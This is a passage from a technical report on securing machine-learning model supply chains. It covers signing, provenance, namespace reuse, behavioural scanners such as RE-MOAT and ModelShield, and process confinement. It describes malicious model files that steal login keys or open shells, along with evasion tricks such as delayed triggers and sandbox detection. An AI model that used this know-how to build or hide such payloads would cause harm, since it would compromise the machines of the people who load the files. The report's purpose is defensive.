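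To verify a model, a user's tool recomputes the digests, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry. It then compares the identity in the certificate with the one the user expects. For example, IBM tells users of its Granite language models to require the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com.

The identity check is the most important, because anybody can open an account and produce a valid signature. Users also need to learn the expected identity from somewhere other than the model's repository. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over the repository can replace the address listed there with their own.

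Publishers also have to sign every file in a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested a common arrangement in which only some files, such as the weights, are signed, so attackers could still change the templates and configuration. Signing the whole release and verifying it at the time of use would have prevented the attack in that study. The same applies to the Transformers flaw in the previous section, which an attacker could exploit through the configuration file alone.

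### Attestations and SLSA levels

A signature over a manifest shows who vouched for the files but not how those files were made. To document that, a publisher needs an attestation, which is a signed statement about an artifact, bound to its hash. The usual format comes from in-toto, an open framework for supply-chain records. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) lists the parts of an in-toto statement: one or more subjects (the files), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the claim itself).

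Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework that uses this format for claims about builds. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record covers the builder's identity, the build instructions and parameters, the environment, and the digests of the components that went in. The current specification grades builds in three levels:

- At level 1, a record of the build exists, but someone could easily forge it.
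- At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record, so changes made afterwards are detectable.
- At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build's own steps, so a malicious build script cannot forge the record.

Some papers, including *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), still describe an earlier version of SLSA with a fourth level that required two people to review each change. A claim of "SLSA level 3" therefore needs a version number.

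For a model, the build is the training run. A level 3 record could show that a particular script and dataset produced the weights, but not that either was harmless. The record also doesn't cover how the model reaches users. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* points out that a signed file uploaded to two registries carries the same signature in both, so users can't tell from the signature which registry supplied their copy.

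### One model from release to download

Most people who run a large model use a quantized copy of the original release, often made by a volunteer with no connection to the developer. Quantization changes nearly every byte, so the developer's signature no longer matches.

Suppose IBM signs the original weights of its granite-4.2-3b model. The popular Hugging Face publisher bartowski converts them to GGUF and quantizes them. Someone else then copies the quantized file to a new repository under another name, and a company downloads it from there.

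| Stage | Integrity | Authenticity | Provenance | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM signs the weights | Users can check the files against IBM's manifest | IBM vouches for them | Known only if IBM also publishes an attestation | The chain starts here |
| bartowski quantizes them | IBM's digests no longer apply | IBM's signature no longer applies, but bartowski could add one | The model card gives some of the settings | Declared, and provable only by repeating the work |
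| Someone re-uploads the file | Unchanged, if bartowski published a digest | Any signature from bartowski still verifies | Survives only if the uploader copies the record | Lost if the uploader omits the base model |
| A company downloads it | Checkable against bartowski's digest, if the company knows to look for it | At best bartowski, never IBM | At best a partial record | At best an unproved claim |

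A signature from the person who quantized the model wouldn't prove that the file came from IBM's weights. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, explain that a dishonest quantizer can validly sign a tampered file. Proving the file's origin requires someone to repeat the quantization and get the same bytes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, a 2025 paper on attestation, makes the related point that developers, fine-tuners and quantizers each need to attest to their own contribution.

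Liu and Tsai measured how often the published information would allow such a repeat. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained GGUF weights. They looked for the original weights, the calibration statistics that guide the rounding, and a record of the quantizer's version and build environment. None of the 198 had all of these.

The result was zero partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment. For 148 of the repositories, the original weights and any calibration statistics were available somewhere. Nineteen model cards listed the release of the quantization software, but none listed the compiler or processor type.

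The researchers tried to reproduce some files anyway. For granite-4.2-3b, they used the information on the card to reproduce 263 of the 363 weight arrays in a popular 4-bit version. The publisher had kept some layers at higher precision than the standard setting, which the card did not mention. Once the researchers copied those choices from the file's header, all 363 arrays matched.

They also tried to reproduce eight files from four Qwen models, and the cards alone were enough for one. The cards left out the precision chosen for each layer, as with granite, and a compiler setting that controls whether a multiplication and an addition are merged into a single operation. Merging them rounds slightly differently and can change the stored weights. With the right precision choices and merging turned off, the researchers reproduced seven files on an x86 machine and five on an ARM machine. The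 two extra failures on ARM came from blocks of zeros, which the two machines store as different bytes with the same numerical value. In a separate test, turning merging off made the machines agree on all four quantization types, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they checked.

The calibration statistics were harder to reproduce. When the researchers recomputed them for one model from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly. Using the new statistics changed 141 of the 335 weight arrays. A publisher therefore has to supply the original statistics with their hash.

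These comparisons covered the weights but not the file's metadata, which includes the chat template. A full check would also have to compare the template with the developer's original.

### Inferring ancestry from the model itself

Many publishers don't declare a model's lineage. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Publishers named a base model for 29.6% of them and training datasets for 7.1%. Some models have no base model to name, but many of the gaps are omissions.

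Researchers have tried to fill gaps in model metadata by examining the models. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) uses the configuration file to recover missing entries. This requires few resources and could help a posture tool complete its inventory. But the recovered entries are weak evidence of a model's origin when someone is trying to deceive, because anyone can copy a configuration file.

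Comparing weights is harder to fool. A fine-tuned or quantized model usually stays numerically close to its parent, so a test can measure the distance between them. Liu and Tsai tested a strict version of this idea, in which a verifier compares a quantized file with an honest rebuild and looks for differences too large for the compiler to have caused. An attacker who spread changes evenly could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights without detection, or about three million in a model with 1.5 billion. The test also missed a targeted change to the model's embeddings, the numbers that represent words.

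Output-based tests use only the model's responses. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test of whether a model had seen particular data during training, based on the probabilities it assigned to the next word. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the test flagged half of the contaminated items. It also flagged 27% in the control condition, where chance would give about 5%, so the sample of 30 was clearly too small to settle much. Tests for a parent model may do better, since a derived model has far more in common with its parent than with any one dataset.

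Even a perfect ancestry test would do little against these attacks. An attacker can take the genuine weights of a well-known model and wrap them in a malicious pickle file. The test would correctly identify the parent model, but loading the file would still let the attacker take over the computer.

### A correctly signed malicious model

A file that attacks its host can also have a valid signature. An employee, or an attacker who breaks into the publisher's training system, might plant code before the model is signed. Google (2025) states that signing lets users trust a model provided that the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised.

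The signature still has some use after an attack. Investigators can search for every copy with the same digest and check the log to see when the model was signed. But only scanning, a restricted loader or confinement could stop the attack when the model is loaded.

### An old version with valid evidence

Suppose a publisher signs version 1 of a model, discovers that its loading script has a security flaw, and signs a corrected version 2. The signature on version 1 remains valid. An attacker who controls the storage can serve version 1 again, and a tool that checks only the signer's identity will accept it.

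*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) discusses this attack in a design for KServe, an open-source platform for running models. The attacker could also substitute a different model signed by the same publisher. The design therefore checks the model's name and, where available, its version, as well as the signer. It also lets an organisation pin a digest, so that the system accepts only one exact set of files.

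Pinning stops the replay, but someone has to change the pin for every update. An organisation that forgets will keep running the flawed version even if nobody attacks it. Kliukovkin leaves open how to prove that a signed model is the latest one.

### An abandoned name with a new owner

Developers usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by its author and name, as in `Author/ModelName`. In 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported that anyone could register an author name after its owner deleted the account. The new owner could then upload a malicious model under the old name, and existing programs would download it. Unit 42 called this *model namespace reuse*.

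In the simplest version, the original model disappears, so programs that use it fail until the attacker publishes a model under the same name. The other version is harder to notice because the programs keep working. When an author transfers a model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If the author then deletes the old account, the redirect keeps working until someone else registers the old account name. From then on, the same request fetches the attacker's model.

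Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered Hugging Face models whose author accounts no longer existed. For each platform, researchers at Unit 42 registered one of these author names, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own server, and deployed it. Both times, they gained access to the environment running the model. On Vertex AI this was a container with limited reach, while on Azure the team obtained the permissions of the model's endpoint. They also found thousands of vulnerable open-source projects.

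Google now scans daily for models with missing authors and blocks their deployment. Unit 42 described the underlying problem as a continuing threat to anyone who fetches models by name alone. It advises organisations to specify an exact revision in the download request, keep a scanned copy in storage they control, and search code for model names, including in default settings and comments. A posture tool could do that search and check whether each author still exists. It should also report redirects, because a redirected model appears to work normally.

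A signature check would stop the attack if it required the original publisher's company identity, which the new account owner doesn't have. It might fail if the required identity were the hub account itself. OpenSSF describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's data-science site, that signs models automatically when authors upload them. A hub that signs this way must never give a deleted account's identity to someone else.

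### When and where to check

A check is useful only if it covers the bytes that the system loads. Kubernetes, which many companies use to run containers, can check a container image's signature before starting it. But in KServe's most common arrangement, a helper program downloads the model after Kubernetes has approved the container. Kliukovkin points out that a check made before the download can't cover those bytes, because the file behind a name can change in the meantime. The design therefore puts the check in the helper program.

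The signature check has to block the model if the signature is missing or the verifier crashes, since an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. Kliukovkin also proposes a warning mode for organisations that are still moving to signed models, but says this mode gives no protection.

Hashing a model as it downloads takes too little time to justify skipping it. For a 140-gigabyte model, it added less than 0.1% to a transfer of about 37 minutes. Hashing after the download added 53%, because the computer had to read the whole file from disk again. Kliukovkin, who wrote the verification design, did not time the signature check. The design was still a proposal in July 2026.

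*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a simpler tool for Python models saved with pickle or joblib. When a developer saves a model, Modelstamp writes a second file with the model's digest and the versions of Python and relevant libraries. Before loading the model, it recomputes the digest and compares the versions. Developers can also add a code made with a secret key shared by the sender and recipient.

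Dhekne tested Modelstamp against eight kinds of tampering, and every result was the one expected from its design. Modelstamp rejected four: a changed model, a changed digest, a signed pair of files replaced by an unsigned pair, and a replacement signed with an untrusted key. It accepted the other four. When no key was used, an attacker could replace both files together or edit the model's description. When a key was used, anyone who held it could forge a replacement, and an attacker could replay an older valid pair. The tests checked whether the program follows its specification, so their results are not a detection rate.

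Modelstamp also correctly identified the library changes in all 14 test cases. Its list of tracked libraries includes scikit-learn and NumPy but not PyTorch or Keras, so it would miss a downgrade to an old PyTorch version with a flawed `weights_only` loader, the kind of change that matters most for security. When it finds a change, it warns the user but still loads the model unless the developer chooses a stricter setting. Checking a one-gigabyte file took 3.3 seconds.

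Dhekne states that Modelstamp does not look for malicious code, make pickle safe, restrict what a model does while loading, detect poisoned weights, identify a public publisher, prevent replay, or guarantee that a model will behave the same even with matching libraries. The tool assumes that the model was trustworthy when the developer saved it.

### Bills of materials and the admission gate

An organisation also needs to record this evidence, and the obvious place is an AI-BOM. The two main formats, SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6, both extend inventories of ordinary software. Nathanson and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory examined how well these formats suit security checks on models.

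They began by designing a very detailed AI-BOM and trying it on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many of the fields asked for information that the publisher had not released or that nobody could verify. The team then built the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework, which favours evidence that a program can generate. It has 41 fields, and the researchers compared 26 of them with the two formats. SPDX had a counterpart for nine and CycloneDX for seven, while 14 had no clear counterpart in either. These are the fields most relevant to a malicious file:

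| Information | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of every file | No | Yes |
| List of every file, including compiled programs | No | Yes |
| Signatures for the release | No | No |
| Digest of the configuration files | No | No |
| Formats that the loader may accept | No | No |
| Results of a scan for formats that can run code | No | No |
| What the loader blocked, and why | No | No |
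| Declared base model | Yes | No |
| Quantization method and adapters | No | No |

Nathanson and colleagues recommend SPDX as the better starting point because it covers model identity and test results well. For the threat of malicious files, however, CycloneDX is the better choice by their own comparison because it has the file list and the digests. They made the comparison in October 2025, and deciding whether two fields correspond is partly a matter of judgement.

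The team also ran AIRS on a compressed version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. AIRS blocked a PyTorch file in an unsafe format and a weights file in which the team had changed one byte. This shows that the checks work in principle, but two test files are too few to measure their reliability.

An AI-BOM offers protection only when someone acts on it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an admission gate that would do this before a model enters a training or production environment. Publishers would supply training claims about the data, code, software environment and settings used to produce the model. They would also supply release claims about its digest, file formats, any custom code, static scan results and the permissions it needs to run. Signatures would tie the training claims to the model's digest, so nobody could reuse them for another file.

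The gate allows, quarantines or blocks each model and records why. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and lists fixes, such as converting the file to a permitted format. If the organisation has a sandbox, the gate can then block the model if it behaves suspiciously there.

This is a position paper, so it has a plan for testing the gate but no results. The plan measures coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule, so a gate that blocked everything would score 100%. The researchers also plan to count false alarms on harmless models, which will matter more to users. They store release claims in CycloneDX 1.6, which, according to Nathanson and colleagues, has no field for permitted formats or scan results. Organisations could add custom fields, but they would have to agree on what the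 fields mean before exchanging records.

### Is validation empty while few publishers sign?

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face model repositories, or 0.21%. These signatures covered individual edits, an older method than the OpenSSF format. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) notes that Hugging Face did not publish its users' keys, which made the signatures hard to verify independently.

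Some large publishers have since started signing models. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and has done so since July 2025 according to Sigstore's developers. IBM signs Granite models. Nobody appears to have published a count of OpenSSF signatures across Hugging Face, so the share of models signed there is unknown. It is probably still small, because signing takes extra work and few users check the signatures.

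A gate that requires publishers' signatures would reject most of the models developers want to use, because those models are unsigned. If the gate made exceptions for unsigned models, attackers could easily get around the check by leaving their own models unsigned.

Organisations can avoid this problem by signing models themselves. A company could download an unsigned model, scan it, convert it to safetensors, remove any scripts it doesn't need and sign the resulting folder with its own key. Its servers would then load only models with that signature. The company wouldn't need the publisher's cooperation, and the OpenSSF tool already supports private keys and certificates.

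Signing a model at intake protects it afterward. An attacker who alters the company's storage can't produce a valid signature, and one who takes over an abandoned Hugging Face name can't reach servers that no longer download from there. The company can also close the gap that Liu and Tsai found by verifying a developer's signed weights and quantizing them itself. It then knows exactly which model it started from, even if outsiders can't reproduce the result.

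The company's signature provides no evidence about what happened to a model before intake. If the first download was malicious and the scan missed it, the company will sign a malicious model and its servers will accept it. A publisher's signature helps here because it can show that the first download is what the publisher released. For the many models without one, the reliability of the company's signature depends entirely on the inspection before signing.

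## Running a model under observation before admitting it

As well as scanning the file before signing it, an organisation can load the model on an isolated test machine, run it on sample input and record what it does to the machine. If the model connects to an attacker's server, the record will show the connection, however well the attacker hid the code in the file.

NIST's control catalogue calls such a test environment a *detonation chamber*. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-44*, it is meant to identify malicious code quickly, not to host that code for long. Observation produces only a verdict on the model and doesn't restrain it after admission. Confinement limits what a process can reach for as long as it runs in production, even if nobody ever discovers that the model is malicious.

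The test environment needs its own strict limits because a malicious model's attack will run there. Ali and Case ran their tests in isolated virtual machines that held no sensitive data.

### Why a model's behaviour should be predictable

A program needs system calls to open files, use the network or start other programs. Loading a model mostly means reading files into memory, and running it mostly means multiplying matrices, which requires no system calls.

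Digregorio and colleagues based RE-MOAT, a monitoring tool they presented in June 2026, on this observation. They call any interaction between a program and its host an action. Let *A* be the set of all actions and *E* the set of actions a program is expected to perform in a given phase of its work. The unexpected actions are those in *A* but not in *E*, and the malicious actions are a subset of the unexpected ones.

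For ordinary software, *E* is hard to write down because programs differ. Even two text editors may use different cache folders. The researchers argue that models differ far less because a model is limited to what its framework can do. Two PyTorch models contain different numbers, but the same PyTorch code loads both. One short list of expected actions can therefore cover thousands of models, and any action outside it is suspicious.

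The premise fails if harmless models often go outside the list, causing false alarms, or if attacks can stay within it and be missed. The evidence so far is much better on false alarms than on misses.

Ali and Case point out that one call to PyTorch's loading function can produce thousands of system calls, many from the framework's own start-up work or from other packages. Some of these calls look alarming. Digregorio and colleagues examined a harmless model that appeared to use the network as it loaded, and found that a supporting library was running a routine probe. Casey and colleagues' earlier tracer treated any such call as a sign of attack, which explains many of its false alarms. A monitoring tool has to separate the model's actions from this background activity, and the three recent tools each do it differently.

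### RE-MOAT's list of expected actions

RE-MOAT first translates system calls into actions, taking their arguments into account. The Linux call `clone`, for example, can start either a new thread inside the program or a separate process, which RE-MOAT treats as different actions. Reading the model file and reading the system's password file are also different actions, although both use the same system call.

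RE-MOAT then needs a list of expected actions for each framework and phase. To draw up these lists, the researchers ran 600 harmless models that they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. They checked each new action by hand to make sure that an attacker could not abuse it, which took between ten minutes and three hours per action. The lists cover loading and inference in PyTorch and Keras, and inference in TensorFlow. Each has between 4 and 21 entries. This is the list for loading a PyTorch model:

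| Kind of action | Expected during loading |
|---|---|
| Reading files | Files in the Python installation and the model's folder |
| Changing files | PyTorch's temporary loading folders |
| Using devices | Printing messages |
| Changing the process's own state | Anything |
| Requesting system information | The time |
| Using the network | Nothing |
| Starting other programs | Nothing |

A component called the orchestrator runs the model. It first imports the necessary libraries and completes their start-up work, so the harmless network probe happens before recording begins. It then sends a signal, calls the loading function and sends a second signal when the function returns. Between the two signals, a component called the tracer intercepts every system call through Linux's debugging interface and compares the resulting action with the list.

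Suppose PyTorch opens `model.pt` for reading, which is expected because the file is in the model's folder. A function call hidden in the pickle then opens `/home/user/.ssh/id_rsa`, a private key for logging in to other computers. Both are attempts to read a file, but RE-MOAT records the second as a violation because its path is outside the permitted folders.

RE-MOAT logs the violation without blocking it, so the attack runs to completion on the test machine. The researchers' general design allows a version that stops the model, but they built and tested RE-MOAT as a scanner. For live monitoring, they recommend a different tracing method because the debugging interface interrupts the program at every system call.

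### What RE-MOAT detected

RE-MOAT detected all 31 proof-of-concept attacks that Digregorio and colleagues tested it on. Twenty-three exploited eight published flaws in Keras and PyTorch, four misused TensorFlow's graph operations, and four exploited a Keras flaw that was not yet public. To imitate the period before a flaw becomes known, the researchers used old framework versions or switched off the relevant protections. They did not change the lists after writing the attacks.

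The researchers had found the unpublished flaw with RE-MOAT's help. While running harmless Keras models, they saw in the log that one type of layer loaded a TensorFlow SavedModel from outside the model file. This appears to be the flaw later published as CVE-2026-1462. The Keras developers confirmed the flaw, which they already knew about.

The 31 attacks pursue variations on only four goals: planting a Python file, stealing a file, revealing the victim's network address, and gaining a way to log in. Each goal requires a file access or network connection that the lists forbid. The test therefore shows that RE-MOAT can catch an attack whichever framework flaw the attacker uses, but not how it would do against an attacker who knows about the lists and tries to stay within them.

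The researchers also collected 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face. They set aside 10,815, mainly because the files needed libraries that were not installed, and loaded the other 77,974. RE-MOAT flagged 23, about one in 3,400. The researchers inspected these by hand and confirmed that all were malicious.

Raising no false alarms is impressive at this scale. At the 5.6% rate of the static scanners that Ali and Case ran on hub models, a collection of this size would produce more than 4,300. RE-MOAT's developers excluded models that need extra libraries, which might have caused some false alarms because they may also behave less predictably. But RE-MOAT also raised none on the PickleBall test set, for which the researchers installed ten such libraries, including those for the YOLO and Flair models that cause problems for other tools. The lists needed no changes for this test.

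Nobody knows how many malicious files RE-MOAT missed on Hugging Face, because the researchers inspected only the files it flagged. They also skipped files larger than 16 GiB and did not run inference on any of the models.

### How ModelShield ties system calls to a model

RE-MOAT reduces background noise by completing start-up work in advance. ModelShield, Ali and Case's tool, instead labels each system call with the model operation that caused it:

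1. ModelShield identifies the model's format, chooses one of five prepared Python environments and generates an input of a suitable type, such as a random image or a sequence of tokens.
2. It wraps the framework's loading and inference functions. When one of these functions starts, the wrapper stores an identifier and the current phase in a table in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The entry is filed under the number of the thread that is running the function.
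3. Small monitoring programs in the kernel record each system call and look up its thread in the table. They use eBPF, a Linux feature for running such programs safely.
4. If the model starts another thread or process, ModelShield passes the label on to it.
5. ModelShield compares the labelled system calls with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour.

Most patterns are sequences of actions. In the pattern for stealing a login key, for example, the model opens the key file, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data over that connection. ModelShield can also compare the number of bytes read with the number sent, allowing for encodings that make data longer. This keeps it from raising an alarm when a model reads a system file and separately downloads its weights.

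RE-MOAT uses an allowlist of behaviour and ModelShield uses a denylist, so they face a trade-off similar to the one in static scanning. Four files in the PickleBall set write a file such as `p0wn3d.txt` to an unimportant location. ModelShield passes them because it has no pattern for that behaviour. RE-MOAT flagged them because the model did not need to write there.

A denylist also needs updating. Ali and Case gave GPT-5.5 the system-call records of 10,000 models that ModelShield had judged harmless. GPT-5.5 found one that ran `touch`, a standard program that creates an empty file, and the researchers added a pattern for it. An allowlist that permits no new programs would not have needed this update. GPT-5.5 also raised false alarms, at least one with high confidence, so the researchers review its suggestions by hand.

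### ModelShield on public hubs

Ali and Case used ModelShield to scan 145,000 models: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face.

The working attack, which was downloaded 108 times, shows why the labels matter. Its repository was presented as containing a Qwen2 language model, which would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but its model file was only 10.2 kilobytes. As the file loaded, it started a command shell through a chain of four processes, the last of which connected to the attacker's server. The system calls that revealed the attack came from processes that PyTorch had not started directly, but ModelShield could still trace them to the loading of that file.

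Ali and Case kept ModelShield running on Hugging Face until 19 August 2026. It scanned 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, including two real attacks. It flagged one of the attacks within an hour of upload, but people had already downloaded the model 126 times. A hub that publishes models before scanning them will always expose some users, but a company can wait for the scan result before admitting a model.

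ModelShield's median analysis took 12.3 seconds, and 90% finished within 35.5 seconds. The static scanners in the same test had medians of 2.5 seconds or less. One copy of ModelShield can process about 4,900 models a day, nearly twice the average daily number in the Hugging Face sample. These times exclude files over 5 gigabytes, and ModelShield stopped any inspection after 300 seconds, so analysing the largest models could take much longer.

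Ali and Case report that 19 of the 41 malicious models acted only during inference, but the true share is probably lower. The 19 include the fake Qwen2 model, and its system-call record shows that the attack began while the file loaded. The TensorFlow attacks described earlier confirm that some attacks do start only during inference. A scan that only loads models, like RE-MOAT's scan of Hugging Face, could miss such attacks, which are almost half of the total by Ali and Case's count.

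### Why ModelShield missed 37 of 84 malicious files

On the PickleBall test set, ModelShield flagged none of the 252 benign models but missed 37 of the 84 labelled malicious, for these reasons:

| Reason | Files |
|---|---|
| The file only prints text | 16 |
| It writes a file in an unimportant place | 4 |
| It compiles code without running it, opens a debugger or rebuilds an array | 3 |
| It needs a Python package that the test environment lacked | 5 |
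| It calls Windows functions, and the test ran on Linux | 4 |
| It contains an error or refers to a missing file | 4 |
| It contains no attack and has the wrong label | 1 |

Ali and Case stress that none of these five misses was a classification error, because ModelShield did not pass any malicious pattern it observed. That is true, but the missed attacks could still have taken over a user's computer. The test environment lacked packages such as `requests`, Pillow and IPython, which many data scientists have installed, so attacks that failed there could have worked on their laptops. Once the researchers installed the missing packages, ModelShield detected all five.

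The other misses matter less. Excluding the files that ran harmlessly, the broken files and the mislabelled one leaves 56 working attacks. ModelShield caught 47 of these (84%) at first and 52 (93%) after the researchers added the packages. Whether the harmless runs should count as misses depends on how the dispute over the test set's labels is resolved.

ModelShield did less well in a smaller check on hub models, detecting 5 of the 8 malicious models that the static scanners had flagged among 10,000. Of the three it missed, two crashed the framework before their hidden code ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it. ModelShield's patterns usually require a harmful step after such a read, while RE-MOAT's list would forbid the read itself.

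### Learning normal behaviour from examples

Writing lists of actions or patterns takes expertise. *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026) presents DynaHug, a tool that instead uses a classifier to learn what is normal. DynaHug records which system calls a PyTorch model makes while loading, and how often. The classifier trains only on harmless models, 2,000 popular ones for a single task such as text generation, and flags any model whose behavior differs too much from theirs.

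In the researchers' own test on text-generation models, DynaHug flagged 1 of 2,025 harmless models and caught 2,011 of 2,025 malicious ones. The researchers had made almost all the malicious models by inserting attack code into harmless ones. DynaHug also caught all 25 real malicious text-generation models, but only 13 of the 17 that extract features, meaning they turn text into numbers for other programs to use.

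In one DynaHug experiment, a classifier given only the set of system calls each model had made missed 339 of the 2,025 malicious models. When it was also given how often each model had made each call, it missed 14. An attack can therefore use much the same set of system calls as a normal load, so a list of permitted calls isn't enough. A monitor must also check the counts, as in DynaHug, or the files and addresses involved, as in RE-MOAT.

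When Ali and Case tried DynaHug on the PickleBall set, it flagged all 336 files, benign and malicious alike. They explain that the classifier was trained on text-generation models, so it treated models for other tasks and from other libraries as abnormal.

That may be only part of the explanation. In another test by Ali and Case, DynaHug gave every model the same confidence score, including a harmless PyTorch model, which suggests that something in the set-up made everything look abnormal. Nambiar and colleagues warn that system-call records vary with the hardware and software environment, so they used a fixed container. They also trained a classifier on models for mixed tasks, and it did nearly as well as the specialised ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.975, compared with 0.980 to 0.985 for the specialised classifiers.

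The mixed-task classifier, which DynaHug's project page offers for download, would have made a fairer comparison. Neither team trained a classifier on one task and tested it on another in the same environment, so the effect of the task alone is unknown. Organisations that want to use DynaHug should in any case retrain it on their own test machines and check it on the kinds of model they use. RE-MOAT's alerts are also easier to review than a classifier's score, because they name the forbidden action and the file involved.

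### Attacks that a test run doesn't trigger

A monitor can detect only what happens during the test. If hidden code fails because a package is missing, the record may look normal. Digregorio and colleagues excluded such files from RE-MOAT's results instead of counting them as harmless. An admission gate should likewise not pass a model that didn't load properly.

Attacks on other operating systems are easier to deal with. An organisation whose staff use Windows can run a second test on Windows. A static scanner running on any machine can also recognise the name of a Windows function.

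Attacks with hidden triggers are harder to detect because they might wait for a certain date, a particular word in the input or the name of the victim's company network. ModelShield's generated inputs are unlikely to contain the right word, and an attacker can easily choose a delay longer than the test.

Nambiar and colleagues tested four evasive attacks: one that checked for a virtual machine, one that waited, one that fetched its code in stages and one that disguised its code. DynaHug detected all four. The check for a virtual machine made that attack easier to detect because it read extra files. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one attack of each kind, and the researchers assumed that attackers would not use tricks against debugging tools.

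RE-MOAT may be more exposed to such tricks, because a program can often detect another program tracing it through the debugging interface. According to Ali and Case, a monitored process can't see eBPF programs. The process could still recognise a test machine in other ways, such as by finding an empty home folder.

Digregorio and colleagues left countermeasures out of RE-MOAT because they know of no model file in circulation that tries to evade this kind of monitoring. That is reasonable for now but may not be for long. Many of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found have names such as "picklescan-bypass-poc", so people are already building files to defeat the scanners that hubs use. If hubs adopt behavioural monitoring, the same people will probably try to defeat that too.

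Observation can also miss harm that involves no suspicious system calls. One of the Keras attacks in RE-MOAT's test begins by using Keras's own functions to switch off safe mode, which changes a setting in the program's memory and needs no system call. RE-MOAT caught the attack because of what the attack did next. A file that only switched off safe mode would probably pass, and the next model loaded in the same process would then be unprotected. The Ollama flaw is similar because the server copied secrets from its own memory into a new model file, and writing model files is part of its normal work.

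### Combining observation with static scanning

Observation helps most when an attacker has hidden code well but the code acts immediately. ModelShield detected all 29 of the published evasion variants that Ali and Case tried on the static scanners. Five of these hid a pickle inside a compressed joblib file. All four static scanners missed them, but ModelShield caught them because it let the framework unpack the file. The result is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because 25 of the 29 variants carried the same payload, an attempt to read a login key, and so tested ModelShield on only one kind of harm.

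Static scanning helps most when the code is easy to read but doesn't run during the test. A scanner can find a call to `os.system` even if the call would run only next month or only on Windows. Scanning is also quick, so an organisation can scan every file and reject known attacks before running anything.

The two methods will often disagree, so the gate needs a rule for handling disagreements. If a hub blocked only the models that both methods flagged, it would raise no false alarms among the 10,000 models but would admit 3 of the 8 malicious ones. If it blocked every model that either method flagged, it would stop all 8 but also block 557 harmless ones.

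A hub could use observation to decide which alerts its staff should examine first. A company that gets only a few static alerts a year doesn't need to let one method overrule the other, because its security team can use the test run's record to see what each suspicious function did. A clean record is useful evidence when the function has an ordinary explanation, such as `getattr` in a YOLO model, but much weaker evidence when the file contains a system command that never ran.

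An attacker can evade both static scanning and a test run by calling a function that is on no denylist and having it wait a month before doing anything. The scanner wouldn't flag the function, and the test would end before the attack began.

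## Confining machine-learning processes in production

Confinement can stop malicious code in a model even if the code is set to run a month after deployment. If the operating system never lets the model server open a login key, the code can't steal that key, no matter when it runs.

### What counts as confinement

Limits on a process count as confinement only if the operating system, a virtual machine or the network enforces them, since hostile code can change anything inside its own process. A Linux system-call filter qualifies because a process cannot remove it once it is in place. Malicious files have switched off Keras's safe mode, so that mode does not count as confinement.

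Several other measures look similar until an attack happens. Suppose that code hidden in a model tries to read a login key and send it to an attacker:

| Measure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Restricted loading | The loader refuses the call if it spots a forbidden function; code that gets past the loader can read and send the key |
| Monitoring | The code reads the key, and a tool records or reports it |
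| Checking the configuration | A tool reports in advance that the server can read the key, but the attack works unless someone acts on the report |
| Confinement | The operating system refuses to open the key, or the network refuses the connection |

Digregorio and colleagues point out that restricted loaders such as PickleBall act only during loading, so they don't protect against code that runs when the model answers a request. Some monitoring tools can kill a process that behaves suspiciously, but this helps only if they react before the data leaves.

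### From user accounts to virtual machines

The simplest way to confine a process is to run it under an unprivileged user account, which can't change system files or read other users' private ones. The process can still read everything that account can. This is a serious problem when a data scientist loads a model on a laptop, because the process then runs under the data scientist's account and can read their keys.

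A container gives a process its own view of files, other programs and the network, so code inside it can't read a key that isn't in the container. But all containers on a machine share its kernel, and *GKE Sandbox*, a guide for Google Cloud's Kubernetes service, warns that ordinary containers can make most system calls. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let hostile code escape the container and take over the machine.

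Seccomp, a Linux feature, reduces that risk by checking each system call against a filter. For example, a filter can stop a process from starting other programs or attaching disks. It can check which call the process makes and the numbers passed with it, but it can't read a file name stored in memory, so it can't allow one file and block another. Someone also has to find out which calls the software needs, and the lists of expected actions from test runs are a useful starting point.

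Landlock, another Linux feature, restricts access to files. A program gives up access to everything except certain folders, and the kernel enforces this limit on the program and any processes it starts. Newer versions can also restrict network ports. The program doesn't need administrator rights to use Landlock, so a small launcher can apply the rules before it starts a model server.

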